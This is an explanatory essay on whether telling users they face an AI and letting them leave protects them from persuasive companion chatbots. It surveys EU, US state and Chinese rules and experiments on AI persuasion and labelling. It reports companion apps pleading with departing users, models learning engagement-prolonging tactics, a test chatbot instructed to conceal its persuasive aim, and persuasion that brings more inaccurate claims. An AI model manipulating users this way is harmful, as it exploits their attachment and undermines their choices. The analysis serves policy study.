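# Disclosure and the freedom to leave as protection against persuasive AI

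## What "told and free to leave" is supposed to achieve

Disclosure and exit are two common safeguards in the regulation of consumer technology. Disclosure means that a company tells people facts about what they are using. Exit means that people can stop using it by ending a conversation, switching off a feature, cancelling a service or moving to another one. Many rules for chatbots, companion apps and social media feeds are based on the assumption that adults can look after themselves if they know what they are dealing with and can leave. That assumption is less safe for conversational AI, because the system can keep sending a person messages while she decides whether to leave.

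A companion chatbot offers a continuing personal relationship rather than help with a task. Suppose a woman who has used one for some months types one evening that it is time for her to head out. The app's reply accepts this but adds that there is one more thing to say before she goes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with a similar exchange and also gives a blunter example: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." The woman has always known that she is talking to software, and she can close the app with one tap. Anyone who thinks disclosure and the freedom to leave are enough protection would therefore see no need for a rule here.

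The company has a motive to keep her. Many companion platforms earn their money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all of these bring in more money when people stay longer. Companies track this as engagement, using measures such as time spent, messages sent or clicks. A typed goodbye is valuable to them because it shows when a user is leaving.

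### The premise

The premise is that an adult who knows the relevant facts about a service and can easily leave it needs no further protection from its influence.

Under identity disclosure, the operator tells users only that they are dealing with an AI system. Under intent disclosure, the operator also tells them what the system is trying to get them to believe or do, and for whom. The woman in the example knows that her companion is a machine, but she may not know whether its developer trained it to prolong conversations. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that very few users fail to realise they are talking to a chatbot. Yet Karpas reports that most of the recent US state bills on chatbot safety centre on transparency or disclosure, not on manipulative design. If Luria is right, regular reminders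 that a chatbot is not human mostly repeat what users already know.

"Little cost" also needs interpreting. Closing an app costs no money, but leaving an AI companion after a year may mean giving up saved conversations, the rest of a subscription and something that feels like a friendship.

The words "no further protection" make the premise a claim that disclosure and the freedom to leave are enough. Hardly anyone denies that honest labels and easy cancellation help, but people disagree about whether a legislature that has secured them needs to do more.

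An informed adult who is free to leave is supposedly able to deal with every kind of influence, including persuasion, manipulation and dark patterns. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is influencing what someone believes or does, whether by good reasons or by other means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, though philosophers disagree about where it starts. A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a settings page that hides the cancel button.

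### What leaving accomplishes

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. People who feel some loyalty will put up with more before they leave.

Exit protects people who leave a bad service because they no longer suffer from it. It also puts pressure on the provider, since managers who see revenue fall have a reason to find out what went wrong and fix it. Economists associate exit with Adam Smith's invisible hand because people who only want to get away from a poor product can end up improving it for everybody else.

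That pressure is important to the premise because it also protects people who notice nothing. Hirschman thought that a declining firm does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving, and the inert ones keep it in business long enough to respond. An inattentive user of a companion app could benefit in the same way when other users get irritated and leave. De Freitas told Karpas that consumers who detect manipulation might eventually turn away from an app.

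Exit is a crude signal, though, because a cancelled account doesn't show why the person left. Hirschman's example is a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to say what was wrong, and its funding gives it little reason to respond. When leaving is easy, a complaint carries more weight because the person complaining might go, but fewer people bother to complain.

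Providers of conversational software may escape the pressure in other ways. An operator who tracks engagement will count a farewell message that pleads with users to stay as a success if it keeps more people than it drives away. A system that adapts to each user could also drop the tactic for those who would quit over it and keep it for the rest, so alert customers would no longer protect inert ones. Hirschman wrote that loyalty delays exit from a declining organisation, and attachment is a large part of what customers of a companion app are paying for.

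### Informed choice and where it comes from

People make an informed choice when they have the relevant facts and can weigh them. The idea has roots in medical ethics and consumer law, and the people who developed it in those fields did not think that disclosure and the freedom to leave would always be enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the ethos of medicine changed over the twentieth century. Patients had trusted physicians' decisions, often on the assumption that the doctor knows best, and the doctrine of informed consent aimed to put them in charge of their own care. *The Nuremberg Code*, which judges issued in 1947 at the end of the trial of Nazi doctors, was an influential text for research on human beings. Its first article makes voluntary consent essential. The subject needs enough knowledge and comprehension to make an "understanding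 and enlightened decision", and must be able to choose without "force, fraud, deceit, duress, over-reaching" or any other ulterior constraint.

The freedom to leave appears in point nine of the BMJ's *The Nuremberg Code* (1996), which lets subjects end the experiment once they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Point ten requires the scientist to be ready to stop if there is probable cause to believe that continuing would result in injury, disability or death. Research subjects therefore did not have to rely on their own decision to leave, but the companion user does, because nothing in the bare premise obliges an operator to end a conversation that is harming her.

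Bioethicists often divide informed consent into elements. Another encyclopedia article called *Informed Consent* lists them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. The same article cites US polls in which most physicians took informed consent to mean either a signed form or a disclosure. Their answer is understandable, because a doctor can document a disclosure far more easily than a patient's comprehension. A chatbot operator can likewise prove that a notice appeared on the screen, whether or not the user understood it.

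The language of informed choice was already prominent in American consumer policy when President Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on Protecting the Consumer Interest* (1962) set out four consumer rights: to safety, to information, to choice and to a hearing in government. Kennedy's proposal on lending relied on disclosure to protect borrowers. Used-car buyers in one study were paying interest that averaged 25 percent a year, and very few knew it. He asked Congress to make lenders disclose the true amounts and rates in advance, without controlling what they charged. President Nixon's *Special Message to the Congress on Consumer Protection* (1969) also spoke of the buyer's right to accurate information for a free choice, and denied that government should guide or dominate individual purchases.

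For medicines, however, Kennedy wanted more than disclosure. He asked for a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug worked before selling it. A borrower can compare two loans once he knows their interest rates, but a patient still cannot tell from a label whether a drug is effective. It is unclear whether someone using an AI companion is more like the borrower or the patient.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1980), a consumer-protection agency, stated the premise more fully in a letter to two senators about what makes a business practice unfair. An injury to consumers makes a practice unfair only if it is substantial, if no benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it, and if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The commissioners said they normally expect the market to correct itself, because consumers will survey the alternatives and avoid the unsatisfactory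 ones.

The commissioners also made an exception for sales techniques that prevent people from effectively making their own decisions. Their examples include servicemen who took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or parts, and dance studio salesmen who would not let a customer leave the room without signing a contract. A companion's farewell message is much milder, and the user can still leave. But the commissioners objected to interference with the decision, and physical obstruction is only one form of it. They also listed undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

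### Four steps

Disclosure and the freedom to leave protect a user only if several things happen in order. The operator has to tell the user the relevant facts. The user then has to notice the influence when it comes, judge whether staying is worthwhile, and leave if it is not. Noticing the influence takes what marketing researchers call persuasion knowledge, which is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. In the example, the woman has to know that the company gains from longer sessions, recognise the "one more thing" as an attempt to keep her there, weigh the conversation against whatever she had meant to do instead, and close the app.

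A failure at any step defeats the safeguard for that user. Someone who never recognises the tactic has no reason to discount it. Someone who recognises it may still misjudge what another hour is worth, and someone who judges well may give up at the cancellation page. The losses also compound. If a hundred people would all be better off leaving, and 80% of those who reach each of the four steps get through it, about 41 will leave. These numbers are invented, but they show how a safeguard can work fairly well at every step and still miss most of the people who need it.

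The safeguard works when users make an informed choice, whether or not they leave. A user who knows the facts, sees the influence and decides on good grounds that the AI's company is worth having has made such a choice.

Judging whether to stay is the hardest of these steps to check from outside. A regulator can verify that a notice appeared and count the clicks it takes to cancel, but nobody can inspect a user's estimate of what staying is worth in the same way. That estimate is also a natural target for any system that gains from continued use. If the system influences it, the user will be deciding with a judgement that the provider helped to form, even if the notice is true and leaving is easy.

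### The case for relying on choice

The premise has lasted for good reasons, including respect for adults, who are entitled to choices that other people find foolish. The woman may like getting a message that begs her to stay. Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness, as De Freitas and colleagues note from earlier research, so a rule that made them colder could deprive people of something they value. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. That inference is weaker when the thing chosen has influenced the person choosing it. Still, an official who overrides her choice needs better evidence of her interests than her own behavior provides, and often won't have it.

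Regulators also struggle to tell good influence from bad. Teachers, friends and swindlers all change people's minds, sometimes with the same words. "Before you go" might introduce a ploy to keep someone talking or a reminder to take medicine. The FTC commissioners conceded that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and said they acted only against substantial, coercive-like practices that caused significant injury.

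They had recent experience of the risks. Herrine (2025), in *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, recounts that in 1978 the agency proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children under eight and some advertising of sugary food to older children. Congress had encouraged the project but turned against the agency under pressure from business, and powerful members threatened to abolish its authority over unfair practices. The 1980 letter was a response to those threats. For decades afterwards, officials preferred disclosure to bans, on the theory, called consumer sovereignty, that informed shoppers discipline firms through what they buy.

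Beales (2003), an FTC official, held that the agency had misused its power in the 1970s by legislating against perceived violations of public policy. Herrine argues instead that the children's proposal was popular with the public, and that the retreat from such rules left sellers with power over consumers that better information could not correct. US agencies moved back towards prohibitions after the 2007 financial crisis, and more decisively under the Biden administration. The episode is good evidence that officials who judge persuasion will meet fierce resistance, but weaker evidence that they judged wrongly.

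Ambrose (2026) raises similar worries about chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, arguing that current proposals define harm vaguely and would burden adult users. Ambrose favours transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards over bans and content restrictions.

Protecting speech is another reason to prefer disclosure. A government with the power to forbid manipulative sentences could use it against opinions it dislikes, whereas a disclosure rule only adds a sentence. According to the FTC letter, the agency had looked to court decisions on consumers' right to receive information for confirmation that restrictions on advertising can hinder informed choice. This argument is strong for advertisements that state prices, but weaker for a message that begs someone not to log off, because that message contains hardly any information.

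Finally, the safeguard is easy to implement, since a notice takes a line of text and a cancel button little more. A mistaken ban does more harm, because it can deprive everyone of a useful product. The FTC commissioners also counted paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate among the drawbacks of any remedy. Ease of implementation is a reason to have disclosure and exit, but it has no bearing on whether they are enough. Even Ambrose, who puts transparency first, advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels to educate users about harms.

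## What current rules make operators disclose and allow

Laws in the European Union, China and twelve US states require operators to tell at least some users that they are dealing with AI. The laws differ on which users must be told and how often. China also regulates what an operator may do once a user asks to leave.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph, given in full in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires the company that markets a chatbot under its own name, called the provider, to design it so that people learn they are interacting with AI. The notice must be clear and reach each person no later than the first interaction.

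Providers can skip the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, and rule it out for systems open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others who may find the AI harder to recognise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but a companion app that anyone can download will probably need the notice, even if nearly all its users already know they are talking to an AI. In an experiment with 1,500 UK adults that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98–99% of the people in every group knew afterwards that they had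 talked to an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. Requiring the notice is still defensible, because it hardly bothers users who already know, and the few who are confused may badly need it.

The notice can be very short, as long as users learn from it that the other party is artificial. The European Commission does not consider it enough to bury a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or announce that a website's services use AI. The stated aim is to help people make informed decisions about what the system produces, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. That is a lot to expect from one fact. Knowing that her companion is a machine gives the woman in the earlier example some reason for caution, but it doesn't help her work out whether the "one more thing" is for her benefit or the company's.

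The Commission asks for more from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking a trip or negotiating a contract. An agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second disclosure covers part of intent disclosure. A companion chatbot also works for a company, but the ordinary chatbot notice omits this.

According to the European Commission, one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually satisfy Article 50. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for AI companions, because users may become attached or dependent, and for chatbots that handle matters such as financial or health advice. It doesn't say how often reminders should appear, but it warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often, so providers have to guess how many to show.

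Article 50 of the AI Act also requires companies that use emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they need not reveal what the system is for. Under EU consumer law, the seller of a companion subscription may have to disclose before the sale that the service runs on AI. A system that meets Article 50 can still be unlawful, because Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems. Article 50 requires disclosure but does not require operators to make leaving easy.

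### The American states

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is communicating with AI and to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington's law goes furthest on honesty about identity. It will require providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only when the user is a minor.

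New York's law was the first to take effect, on 5 November 2025. Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, describes it as covering systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must tell every user, aloud or in writing, that "the user is not communicating with a human". They must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues.

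Someone who talks to a companion for fifty minutes every evening would therefore see the notice 365 times a year and never reach the three-hour reminder. In a seven-hour conversation without a break, the notice would appear at the start and again after three and six hours. The repetition makes the most sense for people who forget, during a long, absorbing conversation, that they are talking to an AI.

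California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires an operator to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. The woman in the example may get no notice, because her app presents itself as an AI companion and she has never thought otherwise. But if the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours of continuing interaction, it must also remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human.

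Unlike New York's notice, the break reminder gives a child a little support in judging whether to stay, because it raises the question. It doesn't help the child answer it, though, and the duty depends on what the operator knows about the user's age. Most of the state laws that protect minors also apply when a provider has reason to know a user's age, and Colorado and Georgia will require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate it, according to Tobey and colleagues.

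SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, along with certain video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. A general-purpose assistant that some people also use for companionship is harder to classify, because the exclusion requires that a bot be used only for the listed purposes.

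An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have given the three-hour reminder to users of any age. It would also have required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging people to use it more. Both provisions were still in the bill in July 2025, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, among its opponents. The final law dropped the limit on rewards and the reminders for adults, leaving adults with a label that is required only under certain conditions. The groups' opposition to the bill doesn't prove that they caused these changes.

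Several states have kept limits on engagement for younger users. Tobey and colleagues find that every state except New York and Rhode Island gives minors extra protection, which generally includes reasonable measures against manipulative engagement features, such as points or rewards, and against emotional manipulation and dependency. So most of these legislatures accept that a chatbot can influence people in ways that a notice does not fix, but they have acted on this mainly for children and have left adults to rely on disclosure.

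### China

Five Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools that offer no such interaction.

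The December 2025 draft would have required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of consecutive use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Article 18 of the final version is milder, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Each time continuous use passes two hours, the provider must remind the user, in the conversation or in a pop-up window, to pay attention to the time spent. This gives the user a fact relevant to whether to stay, and leaves the decision to them.

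Lawyers have read the scope of this reminder differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents it as a measure for users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. In the City-Yuwa translation, those users get a separate pop-up telling them that AI generated the content, and another sentence requires the two-hour reminder without that condition. That wording better fits the broader reading, in which the reminder applies to all users. Under this reading, an adult who talks to a companion for five hours would get reminders after two and four hours. The Measures do not specify how long a pause must be before the count restarts.

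Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way out. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking, or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The draft already contained a duty not to obstruct.

This rule may cover the woman who types that it is time for her to head out. If her message counts as a request to leave, an operator in China that answers with a plea to stay violates Article 19. The operator could argue that she was making conversation, and that a request to leave means pressing a button or typing a set command. Article 19 includes keywords as one way of asking but does not list them, so much depends on whether regulators treat an ordinary goodbye as one. A narrow reading would let the operator plead with her when it has most reason to try to keep her.

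Article 16 may also make leaving easier, because users can copy and delete their chat records. Someone who has spent a year with a companion can keep the conversations, though a transcript won't recreate the same companion in another app.

Several of the Measures apply regardless of what the user chooses. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction at the expense of users' real relationships. They may not psychologically manipulate people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports a prediction by Chen Liang, dean of a Chinese school of AI and law, that the rules will compel providers to stop pursuing immersive experiences and high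 "user stickiness". That would be a change in companies' goals, which a duty to notify users does not require.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin 辛, 2026), a Chinese-language comparison of the two countries, attributes the difference to their assumptions about users. In Xin's account, the New York and California laws leave people to decide rationally what kind of relationship they want with an AI, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach, which Xin studied in draft form, starts from the user's vulnerability. The contrast holds up fairly well for adults, although the Chinese rules also rely on choice when they remind adults of the time and let them carry on. It is too sharp for children, since most of the American states now restrict emotional manipulation of minors.

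### The missing purpose

The table sorts the duties to inform people and let them leave according to the step each duty serves. It includes the EU's rules on political advertising for comparison.

| Rule | Being told | Noticing influence | Judging whether to stay | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI notice by the first interaction | For AI agents, whom they act for (guidelines) | None | None |
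| New York | "Not a human" notice at the start, at most daily, and every three hours | None | None | None |
| California, adults | AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled | None | None | None |
| California, known minors | AI notice, repeated every three hours | None | Break reminder every three hours | None |
| China | AI notice, with a pop-up on signs of dependence | None | Reminder of time spent every two hours | Convenient exit, prompt stop, no obstruction |
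| EU Regulation 2024/900, political advertising | Label on each advertisement | Sponsor, funding and targeting logic | None | Right to refuse targeting and keep using the service |

None of the chatbot rules in the table requires the operator to tell the woman that it earns more when she stays, or whether its developers trained or tested the companion on how long people keep talking.

Everybody knows companies want customers to use their products, but that knowledge is little help in judging a particular message. An AI companion may express sadness when a user says goodbye because the user asked for an affectionate character or because the developers found that sadness lengthens sessions, and the words could be the same in both cases.

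The EU requires much more from political advertisers. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, political advertisements must show who paid for them, according to the European Commission. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the label on each advertisement must name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A longer notice must give contact details, the amounts paid and whether the money came from public or private sources, inside or outside the EU.

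Advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must also explain the logic of the targeting, under Article 19 of the regulation (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). The explanation must include the groups they targeted, the kinds of personal data they used, the goals of the targeting, the reasons for the criteria, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement. A voter who receives an advertisement about pensions could find out that a particular party paid for it and sent it to people over sixty in her district.

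The same regulation gives users an unusual right to refuse targeted political advertising without losing the service. Targeting with personal data requires the person's explicit consent, and anyone who refuses must get an equivalent way of using the online service without political advertising. Article 50, SB 243 and the Chinese Measures don't give companion users a similar right to keep the companion but switch off its attempts to keep them talking, so a user who wants to avoid those attempts has to end the conversation or give up the companion.

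Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose the regulation as a model for rules on persuasive chatbots, although it does not cover them. They would have the notice that a system is AI also state its persuasive aim and instructions. This suits a campaign chatbot well, because somebody has written down what it should argue for. It is harder to apply to a companion chatbot. If developers train a model on signals such as user ratings or return visits, it may learn to plead with people who say goodbye, even though nobody instructed it to. Disclosing its instructions would not reveal this tactic, so a useful disclosure would also have to cover the measures of success the company used in training and testing.

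Even the political rules don't require every disclosure to appear in the advertisement itself. The advertisement must carry the label and the sponsor's name, but the longer notice may be behind a link, so a voter who never clicks will not learn where the sponsor's money came from.

### Checks on compliance

Penalties for breaking the rules vary widely. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. In China the usual maximum is 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, and authorities can double it if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A large company could easily pay that, but Chinese officials can also order it to shut the service down.

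National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50. The EU's AI Office handles some cases, including chatbots whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and the European Commission notes that anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. An official can easily check the first notice by opening the app, but checking periodic reminders takes longer. Without a fixed interval, it is also unclear when a provider has sent too few.

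California enforces SB 243 partly through private lawsuits. People injured because an operator broke the law can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An adult who knew she was talking to software would struggle to show that a missing notice injured her. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. SB 243 limits the reports to those subjects, so they will not include how often minors received the break reminder or how many then took a break.

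Chinese regulators will collect more information. Providers must assess the safety of a service before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are and how the provider handles complaints, and provincial officials review the reports every year. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before they list it. But the required topics listed in the City-Yuwa translation do not include how easily users can leave, and the Measures do not require the results to be published. Outsiders therefore could not use the assessments to find out whether AI companions in China still argue with people who say goodbye.

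Political advertising is much easier to inspect than an AI companion's messages. Regulation 2024/900 provides for a public repository that keeps online political advertisements and their transparency notices for seven years after they last ran, and researchers and journalists can request further information from the companies involved. A rival party can look up an advertisement and challenge what the sponsor disclosed about it. A companion's farewell message goes to one user in a private chat, so nobody else can compare it with what the operator says the system is for unless the user or the company shares the log.

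## Whether disclosure weakens persuasion by chatbots

In most experiments, telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to make its arguments less persuasive. Telling them what the AI is trying to make them believe works better, although about half of the persuasive effect remained in the main test of this kind of notice. Nearly all of this evidence comes from single chats about politics or disputed facts, so it applies only indirectly to someone deciding whether to close a companion app.

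### How far a short chat moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

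The average chat moved opinions by 9.4 points more than the control. A person who starts at 45, mildly against a policy, and shifts by that amount ends up mildly in favour. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

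Much of the effect fades. A month after chatting with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Daily conversations with the same system can renew the effect before it wears off, but neither set of experiments measured that.

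The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. In the 2025 experiments, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The 2026 experiments support this account. The AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, but when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

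More persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 chats and rated 81% of them accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to focus on facts and evidence. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average one. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds, so the falsehoods were probably not what persuaded people. More likely, a model that produces many claims gets more of them wrong.

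Users have trouble telling true claims from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A disclosure has to work by changing how people treat the claims, because it does not correct them.

### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two kinds of disclosure in late July 2026, a week before the EU's chatbot notice became compulsory. Each of the 1,500 UK adults in the study discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot, in what the researchers described as outreach from a campaign for that policy. The researchers took the issues and the chatbot's instructions from the 2025 experiments, choosing issues on which people had been fairly easy to persuade. The chatbot was instructed to argue with facts and evidence and to hide that it was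 trying to persuade.

One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds stating that their partner was an AI chatbot, then a banner repeating this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", along with the position it would argue for, its method, and its actual instructions, including the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot's server had no information about which notice a person had seen.

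Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group with no notice, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and 6.3 points in the group with the intent disclosure.

The first two figures are close, but that doesn't prove that a label has no effect, because an experiment can be too small or too noisy to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the results rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before collecting data, they decided to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as practically no effect. After adjusting for people's starting views and for the issue, they estimated a difference of 0.06 points, with a plausible range from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 2 points, which is well inside the limits. The limits were generous, since 3.7 points is almost 30% of the whole persuasive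 effect, but even a 2-point reduction would be only about a sixth of that effect.

The most likely reason the label failed is that it told people nothing new. Nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI without help, and almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. The labelled group did notice the label, since 97.8% of them recalled it.

The intent disclosure gave people information they lacked, and the researchers estimate that it lowered persuasion on all 60 issues. It would probably have done more if everyone had taken it in, since about a fifth of the people who saw it could not recall it later. In an unplanned analysis, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it cut the shift by about 8.6 points among those who did register it, a large effect for a single card. Still, people shown the card shifted by 6.3 points on average, even though it stated explicitly that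 the chatbot was trying to change their minds and would hide this.

The experiment cannot show which part of the card caused the effect, because people saw the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide that aim together. The orders to hide the aim sound sinister and may have made people warier than the aim alone would have. If a company openly disclosed a commercial aim, the effect might be smaller.

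The study also provides little evidence about whether disclosure makes people leave. Everyone had to complete two rounds before moving on, so nobody could respond to the notice by closing the chat at once. People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages on average than those who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), so they seem to have stayed and argued. But participants in a paid survey have reasons to stay that ordinary users don't, and outside a survey many people might ignore a chatbot that said it was meant to change their opinion.

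The card's effect may also weaken as people get used to it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept. Each person in their experiment saw it before one short conversation, whereas a user of a companion chatbot would see such a notice hundreds of times a year. That notice would also differ in content from a campaign's, and the experiment does not show how people would react to a line such as "this service earns more when you keep talking".

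A smaller shift is not necessarily a better outcome. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rated 95.7% of their chatbot's claims accurate, using the same checking method as the 2025 experiments, so the disclosure made people discount a case built largely on true information. This could be reasonable, since a persuader can mislead by selecting true facts that all support one side. But disclosure is meant to help people make an informed choice, and discounting everything the chatbot says only partly achieves that. An experiment would provide better evidence for disclosure if it made people reject weak or false claims while still accepting good ones.

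### When it matters who is speaking

If the AI label failed only because people already knew AI was involved, it should work on people who don't know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. They told the rest nothing about the author.

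On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points, and the labels made no significant difference. The shift was almost identical with the AI label and with no label, and the plausible range for the difference was about −1.7 to +2.0 points. This was true even though the AI label gave many readers new information. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

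Lack of novelty is therefore not the whole explanation. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, well-argued messages persuade people regardless of who wrote them. This makes sense, because an author's identity is weak evidence about whether an argument is sound. But their label described the AI as an expert trained in US policy, which could have offset any distrust of machines, and they had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. A plainer label on text with uncorrected errors might weaken persuasion more.

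Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and then had GPT-4o argue against it over two rounds. Some participants read that they would chat with an AI, and others that they would chat with an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, whichever description people had read. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly wrote afterwards as if they had talked to a human, and 21% suspected an AI, which weakens this comparison. Even so, people who thought their partner was human did not change their minds significantly more than those who thought it was an AI.

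A more recent experiment found, by contrast, that a chatbot persuaded people less when they believed it was an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 debate Covid-19 conspiracy theories with people who held them and had negative attitudes to the vaccine. The final sample was 554 people, including a control group that chatted about the fire service. Confidence in the theory dropped by about 7 points among those who believed they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a person, such as a trainee journalist. The researchers had expected people to be more persuaded by an AI, because they thought people would find a machine more neutral and less threatening, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

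Part of that gap may come from how Ballot and colleagues selected their sample. They removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left the more trusting ones in that group, but they did not filter the AI group in an equivalent way. The people they removed did not differ significantly from those they kept in starting belief, age or education, and the gap remained after they adjusted for a difference in gender. However, they did not compare how trusting the two sets were. The topic may also have contributed to the gap, because people may care more about the source when their own health is at stake. Attitudes to chatbots may also have soured since Boissin and colleagues collected their data.

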